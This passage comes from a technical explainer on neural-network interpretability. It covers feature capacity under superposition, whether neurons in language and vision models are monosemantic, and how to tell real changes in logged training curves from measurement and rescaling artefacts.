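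The thresholds depend on the model. In the autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues, capacities stayed close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance and frequency, because those networks tend to arrange features in small groups, such as opposite pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature could remain in superposition even when orders of magnitude more important than the others. In the quadratic model, a feature 2.5 times as important as each of the other five always gets its own dimension.

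### How the allocation changes in toy training runs

The rule describes the best allocation, but training may reach it indirectly or settle on a different one. Elhage and colleagues plotted each feature's capacity during training in a toy model whose features ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped between capacities and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same time. They suspect that smooth loss curves in larger models consist of many small jumps like these, and Kangaslahti and colleagues later made a similar argument for language models.

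Total capacity hardly shows such changes, because random vectors already use most of the space. N random vectors in d dimensions each have a capacity of about d/(d + N − 1). For 400 features in 30 dimensions, a size Elhage and colleagues used, this is 0.07 each and 28 in total. If training ends with 60 features in opposite pairs and 340 absent, the total rises by only 7%, to 30, although most features have lost their capacity and the rest have about seven times as much as before.

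Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, studied six features in a plane, with only one present at a time. They proved that several regular polygons are critical points, where the gradient is zero, so training can linger near them. This fits the long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss that they observed. Three of these arrangements compare as follows:

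| Arrangement | Capacities | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, with zero predicted for the sixth feature | 2/5 for five, 0 for one | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon, with the average predicted for the sixth | The same | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 1/3 for all six | 0.0482 |

From the first row to the second, only an output bias changes, so the loss falls by 10% but every capacity stays the same. From the second to the third, the sixth feature gets a capacity of 1/3, taken equally from the other five. Total capacity stays at 2 throughout, although the loss falls by 30% overall. Chen and colleagues found that training tends to move from simple arrangements with high loss to more complex ones with low loss.

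Correlations between features also affect how a model reaches its final arrangement. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model on two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, it first learned a linear solution similar to principal component analysis. Later, the features often formed an octahedron in which each opposite pair contained one feature from each set, giving every feature a capacity of 1/2. The intermediate arrangements differed between runs.

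All these runs used synthetic data. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) point out in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* that the 2022 toy models also covered only the case of unlimited data, so they can't show how allocation changes when a network starts to memorise repeated examples.

### Overlap by accident

Features can share a neuron even when a network has at least as many neurons as features, as Lecomte and colleagues show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* At random starting weights, each feature happens to correlate most strongly with one neuron. Training strengthens that link, and a penalty on activity removes the weaker ones. If two features start out most strongly linked to the same neuron, they can end up sharing it. Noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

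With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron. In half of these cases the two features have opposite signs, so a ReLU readout can separate them and the loss doesn't push them onto different neurons. This gives roughly n²/(4m) shared neurons. For 256 features, that is 64 out of 256 neurons, or 4 out of 4,096.

Features that share a neuron in this way each have a capacity of 1/2, just as if they had competed for space, but the total capacity distinguishes the two situations. With 4,096 neurons, four of them shared, the total is 252, so more than 3,800 dimensions are unused. This calculation assumes that only one feature is present at a time. If two features often occurred together, sharing a neuron would cause errors and training might separate them.

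Neurons can also respond to several features because the feature vectors are orthogonal to one another but not aligned with the neuron axes. In that case, each feature still has a capacity of 1.

### Estimating capacity in a language model

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so W has to come from an estimate, such as the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder. The calculation itself takes little time. There is no need to compare every pair of latents, because the denominator depends on W only through a d × d matrix:

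```
M           = W Wᵀ                        # d × d, one column of W per feature
numerator   = (W_i · W_i)²
denominator = W_i · (M W_i)
C_i         = numerator / denominator     # 0 if W_i is zero
```

The result depends heavily on the size of the dictionary. The total capacity can't exceed d, the number of coordinates, so the average over N latents can't exceed d/N. In Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 coordinates, the average is at most 12.5% with 6,144 latents and 0.8% with 98,304. Comparisons are therefore meaningful only when the dictionary size is fixed, and they also need a baseline of random vectors with the same lengths as the dictionary's vectors.

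Errors in the dictionary distort the calculated capacities of individual features. If the autoencoder splits one isolated feature into two latents with the same direction, each gets a capacity of 1/2 instead of 1. If it misses a feature, that feature's overlaps are absent from the denominator, so the capacities of the features it overlaps with come out too high.

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that features that often occur together cause both splitting and hedging, a related error in which a latent mixes several features. It also argues that both errors can affect narrow autoencoders as well as wide ones. How often features occur together also influences how a network arranges them, so a change in the text could alter the estimated capacities by changing both the model and the autoencoder's errors.

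An autoencoder can score well on tests without having learned accurate directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

One also has to choose the length of W_i. Many autoencoders fix every decoder vector at length 1, so one has to multiply it by the latent's typical activation. Suppose two latents have opposite decoder vectors and are equally strong when active, but one is active on 10% of tokens and the other on 1%. Using the root-mean-square activation over tokens where each latent is active gives both a capacity of 0.5. Using the root-mean-square over all tokens gives the more frequent latent 0.91 and the other 0.09. Either choice can be reasonable, but the second makes capacity depend on activation frequency, so it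 can't provide independent evidence that frequent features get more capacity.

Existing measurements of language models during training cover parts of this calculation. *Crosscoding Through Time* uses a relative decoder norm, which divides a latent's decoder norm at the second of two checkpoints by the sum of its norms at both. A latent with a norm of 1 at both checkpoints scores 0.5. Its score would be the same if a new feature had appeared along the same direction and halved the latent's capacity, because the measure doesn't include overlaps between features.

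Another approach is to track how many concepts each neuron responds to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) cites work by Wu and colleagues that did this during training, and points out that such studies don't check whether the concepts share a word. A neuron that responds to "bank" both in texts about rivers and in texts about finance might seem to represent two concepts when it only detects the word.

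A crosscoder's decoder vectors would allow a fuller measurement, because the latents stay the same at every checkpoint. One could calculate C_i at each checkpoint with the code above, then repeat this with a second seed and another dictionary size. If a feature's capacity rises relative to the random baseline in every version, the change is less likely to come from the estimator.

### Inferring capacity from simpler measurements

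Frequency, sparsity, norms and rank are easier to measure than capacity, and each is related to it under certain conditions:

| Measurement | Relation to capacity | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | In the pentagon experiment, a feature that occurred more often got more room | Four equally frequent features can have capacities of 1, 0.60, 0.40 and 0 if their importance differs |
| Activation sparsity | When features are rarely present, sharing dimensions costs less | Rotating two features at right angles by 45 degrees makes each activate two neurons instead of one, but both capacities stay 1 |
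| Norm of W_i | In a group with equal singular values, capacity is proportional to squared length | A vector at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1 whether its length is 0.1 or 10 |
| Rank of W | It limits the total capacity | Capacities of 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 and of 1, 1, 0 both occur at rank 2 |

Even together, the four measurements don't determine capacity. Consider two arrangements of three feature vectors, where one is the opposite pair with a third vector at right angles and the other is the crowded arrangement of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). In both, every vector has length 1 and the singular values are 1.41 and 1, so norms and all measures of rank agree. Rotating both arrangements by 10 degrees makes every feature activate both neurons, so sparsity agrees as well, and the features can occur equally often. Distinguishing the arrangements requires the dot products between the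 feature vectors, which give capacities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in the first and 0.67, 0.67 and 0.5 in the second.

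## Whether sparse activity or sparse weights make neurons easier to interpret

Calculating capacity requires feature directions, and estimating them with an autoencoder adds errors. If individual neurons had clear meanings, one could read many features directly from a log of neuron activity. People often expect sparsity to help with this. They may mean either that neurons that rarely fire are clearer or that training a network to be sparse makes its neurons clearer. In an October 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most neurons in ordinary networks are already clear, which would make such training unnecessary.

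### Whether rarely firing neurons have clearer meanings

Sparse probing, an early method for finding meaningful neurons, trains a linear classifier to predict whether a feature is present from the activations of only k neurons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed for over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to a particular context, such as French text. In early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated word combinations, and identifying any one combination took several neurons together. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but not for every feature.

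"Sparse" here refers to the number of neurons needed for a feature, not to how often a neuron fires. A probe can succeed with k = 1 even if the neuron also responds to other things. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of French tokens and 1% of other tokens. On a test set that is half French, it classifies 94.5% of tokens correctly. But if French makes up only 0.1% of ordinary text, only about 8% of the neuron's firings in that text are on French tokens.

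A rare neuron can still respond to several things because, as the theory of superposition predicts, sharing costs little when features seldom occur together.

A neuron can also respond to unrelated inputs but produce a single output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the residual stream both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention "John". In other cases, the inputs may share something that people don't recognise as a concept, a possibility raised in the discussion of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

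Neurons that rarely fire can also seem easier to interpret than they are, because there are fewer examples to inspect. Suppose 90% of a neuron's firings come from one feature and 10% from another. Ten randomly chosen firings will all come from the first feature 35% of the time, and twenty will do so 12% of the time. The problem is worse if many of the firings come from the same document, or if people inspect only the strongest firings and the second feature activates the neuron weakly.

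*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, depends more on a neuron's strong firings than on its weak ones, and that the strong firings can be described more precisely. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. This doesn't show that neurons with low activation frequency are easier to interpret, because every neuron has a top 3% of activations, even one that is active on every token.

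To test that directly, one could sample neurons from the same layer in several frequency bands and inspect firings from the same number of documents for each. Each neuron's frequency band should be hidden from the people or models judging the neurons.

### Training for sparse activity

Researchers can train a network to use few neurons without checking whether those neurons are easier to interpret. Cetin and colleagues, for example, judged their L1 penalty by accuracy and speed, which don't measure how well a person can understand the neurons.

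Bai and Ma (2024) measured interpretability more directly in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*. They compared GPT-2 with CRATE, a transformer that replaces the usual MLP with a sparse-coding step. This step computes coefficients for representing its input as a combination of learned directions. It subtracts a fixed amount from each coefficient and applies ReLU, so that small coefficients become zero.

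A language model described each neuron from text that activated it, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The neuron's score measured how accurate those predictions were. CRATE's scores were up to 103% higher than GPT-2's, but a large relative improvement can still leave a score low. For example, a score that rises from 0.05 to 0.10 has doubled but still indicates a poor description. The two models also differ in architecture, not just in how sparse their activity is, so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

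The sparsity curves for CRATE and GPT-2 differed during training, but the measurements came from different places in the two architectures. CRATE's ReLU also produces exact zeros, which GPT-2's GELU almost never does. The gap between the curves therefore doesn't measure how much training increased CRATE's sparsity. A fairer comparison would measure what each unit adds to the residual stream and apply the same relative cut-off in both models. One could then check whether interpretability scores rise at the same checkpoints as sparsity.

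### Training with sparse weights

Sparse weights limit the connections between neurons rather than how often the neurons fire. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each optimiser step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero, so these models combine very sparse weights with mildly sparse activity.

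To find the circuit for a task, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, researchers searched for a small set of nodes that could still do the task when all other nodes were fixed at their average values. The nodes included neurons, attention channels and coordinates of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream of a weight-sparse model would turn many zero weights into nonzero ones, so there is more reason to expect individual coordinates to be meaningful than in a dense model.

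Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Circuit size was measured by the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the selected nodes. This favours sparse models even if they need just as many neurons. If 20 nodes feed into 20 others, a dense matrix gives 400 edges, while a matrix with one nonzero weight in 16 gives about 25. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to follow, but they don't show that each neuron has a clearer meaning. Reporting the number of nodes as well would help separate the two.

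*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It tested a sparse model trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as a dense control. It found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had individual explanations, which was not true of dense models. The restriction to nonzero weights matters because counting zeros as interpretable would inflate the result. If 999 of 1,000 weights were zero, the total would be at least 99.9% even if nobody understood the remaining one.

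At a fixed model size, setting more weights to zero worsens predictions, although a larger model can partly make up for this. OpenAI researchers estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. They also trained sparse models together with linear maps, called bridges, that translate between the activations of a sparse model and those of an existing dense one. This could let researchers study parts of a dense model without replacing it.

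Small circuits don't always require sparse weights. In the dense Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, a forum post about the dense Gemma-2-2B, also reports that small sets of neurons have large effects on the output. But it often describes these neurons by their roles, such as selecting an answer or suppressing generic tokens, rather than by clear meanings.

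### The claim that ordinary networks are already clean

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers blamed superposition for problems mostly caused by poor tools and network design. His main figure for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which divided each neuron into two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

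The share of whole neurons with one job could be much lower. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still differ. Anyone checking the claim should therefore count positive and negative activations separately, because a log of absolute values combines them.

The 90% figure also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both problems. One neuron fires strongly for the *Titanic* and weakly for other voyages and steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job broader. He says some of its seemingly unrelated firings come just before the word "boat", a pattern his tool missed because it used only earlier text.

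Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as the result of "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to related inputs as it learns. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" later responded to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had two unrelated meanings.

The essay also reinterprets a well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes inhibit it.

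Cammarata found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer, but 99–100% were easy to interpret after improvements to the architecture that left the model's size and training data unchanged. He then trained versions that differed in size by up to a factor of 300. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

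If this holds more widely, a network can save capacity by merging related features instead of packing unrelated ones into the same neuron. Merging can lose the distinctions between related features. A network with one neuron for all cars may be unable to tell a taxi from a police car, whereas one that represents cars and cats in the same neuron can still tell them apart if other neurons provide the missing information.

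Neurons that are easy to interpret would not rule out superposition elsewhere in the model, such as in the residual stream. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter model has 196,608 MLP neurons, but its residual stream has only 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 of the neurons' output vectors can all be at right angles to one another.

### Objections to the audit

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-authored the 2023 work on sparse probing, called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks its definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of its examples still look like neurons with multiple meanings.

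This is a serious problem for the 90% estimate, because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of inputs. Cammarata's reinterpretations are sometimes convincing. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes an example from the essay in which a neuron fired on "pr", strings of encoded web addresses and some Bengali. Decoding the addresses and translating the Bengali revealed more "pr" words. But the more effort someone puts into finding a connection, the more likely they are to find one that the network doesn't use.

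Researchers could help measure this risk by creating artificial neurons, each combining the top activating texts of two unrelated neurons. They could then give these to the same people and tools alongside real neurons, without revealing which are artificial. If 30% of the artificial neurons appeared to have one main function, the 90% estimate would be much less impressive.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI judged about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but thezvi warns that this figure isn't directly comparable with the later 90%. A closer comparison uses the same model, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points. Since the model's weights haven't changed, the increase must come from better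 tools, different criteria or both.

Nanda also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that plays a dangerous role only when it fires together with a representation of socks. A description of that neuron could be correct on most text and still miss the combination. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) similarly says that interpretability was partly meant to anticipate problematic behaviour in unexpected situations, which ordinary text may not include.

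### What the follow-up studies add

Cammarata's revisions and the technical companion by Tigges and colleagues narrow the claim. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the InceptionV1 neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, that is, they have multiple unrelated meanings. They group each neuron's strong firings by how they interact with other parts of the network, and find that most neurons have either a single group or one that matters far more than the rest.

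Tigges and colleagues also tested descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test can be easy to pass with a description that is too broad. If a neuron detects Colorado, "places in the United States" may work almost as well as "Colorado", because most random passages mention no American place. Passages about Utah or Wyoming would be a harder test. In another experiment, they replaced strong activations with values predicted from the description, which restored 73% of the performance that such a replacement could recover. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses.

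Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A neuron can pass this test and still respond to unrelated contexts, as the "John" neuron does, so the result doesn't show that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. A second article by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

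### How many neurons a token needs

A model can have easily interpreted neurons and still be hard to understand if every token uses too many of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the experts chosen for each token, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss was 2, perplexity rose by about 6%, well above the 1% increase that the CETT-PPL-1% metric allows.

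The 7.8% also excludes the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculates in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed for the same rise in loss to 12%.

inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons per token, but a larger number:

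| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed to keep the overall loss low fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. A full account of one token therefore involved about 20 times as many neurons, despite the greater sparsity. This doesn't test whether each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine in a separate labelling study. A particular behaviour may also depend on far fewer neurons than the overall loss does.

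In mixture-of-experts models, the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mostly code, the expert's neurons will fire mostly on code, even if they would also respond to other text. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't repeated this check on the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

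### Testing the branching claim with checkpoints

Cammarata reports that neurons branch into related features in every case he has followed through training, including the least interpretable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1. These examples are useful evidence, but they don't show how common branching is. A stronger test would be to choose neurons at random from an early checkpoint and follow all of them, including those that die or never become interpretable.

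The log would need counts for each type of input on a fixed probe set. These made-up counts, per million tokens, show three possible histories for a neuron that begins by detecting "iy":

| History | Step 2,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching | "iy" 100 | "iy" 100, "diy" 60 | "iy" 100, "diy" 60, "do it yourself" 40 |
| Replacement | "iy" 100 | "iy" 20, "diy" 60 | "do it yourself" 90 |
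| Unrelated addition | "iy" 100 | "iy" 100, court opinions 60 | "iy" 100, court opinions 60, chess 40 |

Here "iy" excludes "diy", so no firing is counted twice. Shares alone would be misleading, because the share for "iy" falls in all three histories, even when its count stays at 100.

To judge whether a new text is related to the old ones without relying on an explanation invented afterwards, one can measure the cosine between the block's input vectors for the old and new texts at the checkpoint before the neuron starts responding to the new text. Inputs that activate the same neuron tend to point partly along its input weights u, so some similarity is inevitable. If two inputs each have a cosine of 0.3 with u and are otherwise at right angles, their cosine with each other is 0.09. It is therefore better to remove the component along u before comparing them, and to use inputs that other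 neurons in the same layer have newly started responding to as a baseline.

Checkpoints can also show whether changes to the neuron's own weights contributed to a new response. Suppose the neuron does not respond to "do it yourself" at step 10,000 but does at step 50,000. One can apply its weights from step 10,000 to the inputs it receives at step 50,000. If it responds, changes in earlier layers were enough to produce the new response. If it responds only with its weights from step 50,000, changes to its own weights mattered too.

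Finally, one can compare runs with different random seeds. If relatedness determines which inputs share a neuron, the same pairs should share neurons in many runs, while arbitrary packing should produce less agreement. The PolyPythias models would suit this test because they include repeated runs. The comparison should match pairs by how often each input occurs and how often the two occur together, because superposition also makes features that rarely coincide more likely to share a neuron, and this tendency could recur in every run.

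## Testing whether a logged change reflects a change in capacity

A logged curve can change because the measurement changed, because a training setting changed, or because the weights changed scale without altering the function the network computes. It makes sense to rule these out before concluding that the network uses its neurons differently or that more of its capacity now goes to some features. Checks that need only stored checkpoints should come before those that need new training runs.

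### Ruling out the measurement

The comparison has to use the same tokens and the same cut-off for both checkpoints. Two more checks need little computation. The first is to split the probe documents at random into two halves and calculate the change in each. If the halves disagree, the sample has too few documents. The second is to repeat the count with cut-offs ten times higher and ten times lower. If the direction of the change depends on the cut-off, the finding isn't reliable.

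The change should also be larger than the difference between runs that share the same settings. Wild and Anderson give two figures for the share of first-layer neurons in use at the end of training under what they call the standard setting, 13.3% in one table and 22.7% in another. They don't explain the gap. The choice of text probably isn't the reason, because adding more sequences activated hardly any new neurons in this layer. In the other five layers, the two tables differ by at most 3.6 percentage points.

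Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.002 raised first-layer use from 13.3% to 24.8%. That increase is hardly larger than the difference between two runs at 0.003, so it is weaker evidence of an effect than the rise to 37.4% at 0.001.

Several runs with different seeds can show the same change by chance. If a measure is equally likely to rise or fall, it rises in three out of three runs one time in eight, and in five out of five runs one time in 32. Repeating a large run takes a lot of compute, but one can instead continue training from a saved checkpoint several times, with the data in a different order each time. This captures only the variation that arises after the checkpoint, so it underestimates how much full runs differ.

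### Ruling out the training settings

The learning rate and weight decay affect how large the weights become. In five Pythia models, Ding found that the typical weight size at the end of training roughly followed √(peak learning rate / weight decay), with a correlation of 0.94. Individual models deviated from the fitted line by 7% to 36%. But all five used the same weight decay, so this comparison tests only the combined effect of learning rate and model size, which both varied between the models.

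The formula isn't accurate enough to correct a logged norm curve. OLMo-1-7B and OLMo-2-7B have the same published peak learning rate and weight decay, yet typical weights in OLMo-2-7B are about five times as large. The schedule is therefore better used to flag changes that the learning rate may have caused, such as a norm that changes direction when warm-up ends or learning-rate decay begins.

Changing the optimiser can affect several measures at once. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained GPT-2-small with AdamW and with Muon. The average stable rank of its linear layers was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. The validation losses were close, at 3.010 and 2.974, so the difference in stable rank doesn't by itself show that the Muon model had learned far more varied features.

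Liu and colleagues also found sparser activations with AdamW, especially at the inputs to linear layers. They measured this after 4,000 steps by dividing each vector's L1 norm by its L2 norm and the square root of its length. Their explanation is that each optimiser limits its updates by a particular norm, which in turn favours certain activations. For Adam, the relevant bound is

```
largest output of W  ≤  (largest absolute weight in W) × (L1 norm of the input)
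```

They argue that this acts like an L1 penalty on the input, and L1 penalties are known to produce sparse vectors. The bound alone doesn't push the L1 norm down, so the argument is incomplete. But when they compared five optimisers, the ones whose bound contains the input's L1 norm produced sparser inputs.

A penalty on activity can also change which layers are most active. In Cetin and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, activity peaked around layer 13 without the penalty and around layer 6 with it, although task accuracy was almost the same. With the strongest penalty, there were two peaks, one near the second layer and one in the last. The most active layer is therefore not necessarily the one where the task requires the most neurons.

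Branching the run just before the change and varying one setting between the branches tests that setting's effect directly. The branches should be compared at equal loss as well as equal steps, because a lower learning rate may simply move the model to a different stage of learning.

### Different weights, same function

Take a ReLU neuron with input weights u, a bias b and output weights v. Multiply u and b by a positive number c, and divide v by c:

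```
before:  h  = ReLU(u · x + b)               the block adds h v
after:   h' = ReLU(c u · x + c b) = c h     the block adds (c h)(v / c) = h v
```

This works because ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z) when c is positive. The neuron also fires on the same tokens, since multiplying z by a positive number doesn't change its sign. As *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes, every hidden neuron can have its own c, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the same operation for any network that can be drawn as a graph of neurons.

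The weight statistics can change considerably while the layer's output stays the same for every text. If c is 3 for half of a layer's neurons, the RMS of the input weights more than doubles, and Gaussian weights falsely appear heavy-tailed, as they do when matrices with different scales are pooled.

Training can cause such changes by itself. With plain gradient descent in small steps and no bias, the loss leaves ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² unchanged, while weight decay shrinks this difference towards zero. If a neuron starts with ‖u‖ = 4 and ‖v‖ = 1 and its function stays the same, both norms drift towards 2, which halves the input norm.

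**Gated units.** In a SwiGLU block, the up-projection weights take the place of u. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows that multiplying them by c and dividing the down-projection weights v by c leaves the block's output unchanged. Because the up branch is linear, c can be negative, which reverses the sign of every activation. A neuron that was positive on 90% of tokens is then positive on 10%. A frequency that counts only positive activations can therefore change while the block still computes the same function.

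*Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that the gate weights can't be rescaled this way, because SiLU's output isn't proportional to its input. Doubling an input of 1 raises the output from 0.73 to 1.76 instead of 1.46. GELU's output isn't proportional to its input either, so Pythia's MLP neurons, which use GELU without a gate, can't be rescaled exactly.

Rescaling can change a calculated capacity without changing a gated block's output. Suppose two features produce activations of (1, 1) and (1, −1) on two of the block's neurons. These vectors are at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1. Rescaling the first neuron by c = 3 changes the vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 8 and their squared lengths are 10, so each capacity falls to 100/(100 + 64), or 0.61. Calculating capacity from residual-stream vectors avoids the problem, because this rescaling leaves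 the stream unchanged.

For other measures, these replacements also stay the same:

| Measure that rescaling changes | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Length of u or v | ‖u‖ × ‖v‖ |
| Weight histogram, kurtosis or singular values | The same measure after choosing c so that ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ for every neuron |
| Frequency above a fixed cut-off | Frequency with the cut-off applied to the absolute value of h × ‖v‖ |
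| Length of the gradient for u | Dot product of u with its gradient |
| Capacity calculated from the neurons' activations | Capacity calculated after multiplying each activation by its neuron's ‖v‖ |

The fourth row works because rescaling divides the gradient for u by c while multiplying u by c.

The original norms are still worth logging, because they affect later training. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) rescaled SwiGLU models without changing the function they computed, then trained them for 30,000 steps. In a 48-layer model, ordinary training ended with a perplexity 34.78 higher than training with a method that corrects for the rescaling. The corrected run finished close to the 28.48 of a model that had not been rescaled. Each setting had only one seed, but the gap is large.

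**Weights followed by normalisation.** Some models, such as Qwen3, normalise their queries and keys. If w holds the weights that produce one head's queries, multiplying w by a positive number has practically no effect, because the normalisation divides it out. The loss therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of w, and the optimiser's settings determine its length.

The gradient is at right angles to w, since moving along w doesn't change the loss. An update of length s at right angles adds s² to ‖w‖². With learning rate η and weight decay λ, decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. The two balance when

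```
‖w‖ = s / √(2ηλ)
```

For AdamW, s is about η√C, where C is the number of weights in w. This gives the formula in *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023):

```
‖w‖ = √(ηC / (2λ))
```

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore eventually reduces the norm to 32% of its old value. The angle that w turns per step, roughly s/‖w‖, also ends up at 32% of its old value. Immediately after a sudden cut, the angle is at 10% because the norm hasn't shrunk yet. Someone who logs only the angle between checkpoints could mistake this slowdown for features settling into their final directions.

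*Towards Guided Descent* (2025) describes how weight decay brings all normalised layers towards the same ratio of update to weight. Similar rates of change in two layers therefore don't show that they are learning at the same pace. Reaching this equilibrium can also take longer than the whole training run. With the peak learning rate and weight decay of Pythia-410m, ‖w‖² would take about 167,000 steps to move 63% of the way to its equilibrium value, and that model trained for 143,000 steps.

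### Masking the unused neurons

A change that passes these checks may still not affect what the network can do, and testing this requires an intervention. At step 50,000 of a million, Wild and Anderson identified the neurons in their six-layer ReLU model that were silent on the current batch of 8,192 tokens, about 30% of all MLP neurons. They held those neurons at zero for the rest of training and found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they masked the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

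Masking a silent neuron can't change the output on the batch used to select it, because the neuron already contributes zero there. The experiment therefore tests whether the neurons mattered on other text or would have become useful later. Neither effect was large enough to detect, which is good evidence that most of these neurons were unnecessary by step 50,000.

The random control is a weak comparison because about 70% of the neurons it removed were in use. A stricter control would mask rarely firing neurons in the same layers. Average accuracy is also insensitive to rare features. If the masked neurons helped with only one token in 100,000, masking them would lower accuracy by at most 0.001 percentage points. Measuring the loss separately on text that activates the masked neurons would better test whether they served such features.

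### Retraining with narrower layers

If a layer uses 7,455 of its 32,768 neurons, it might seem to need only 7,455. Wild and Anderson tested this by training a new model in which each layer had only as many neurons as the first model had used:

| Layer | Used in first model | Share | Used in narrower model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,455 of 32,768 | 22.7% | 1,364 of 7,455 | 18.2% |
| 2 | 24,807 of 32,768 | 75.7% | 18,529 of 24,807 | 74.6% |
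| 3 | 22,743 of 32,768 | 69.4% | 16,079 of 22,743 | 70.6% |
| 4 | 24,478 of 32,768 | 74.7% | 19,455 of 24,478 | 79.4% |
| 5 | 27,926 of 32,768 | 85.2% | 24,171 of 27,926 | 86.5% |
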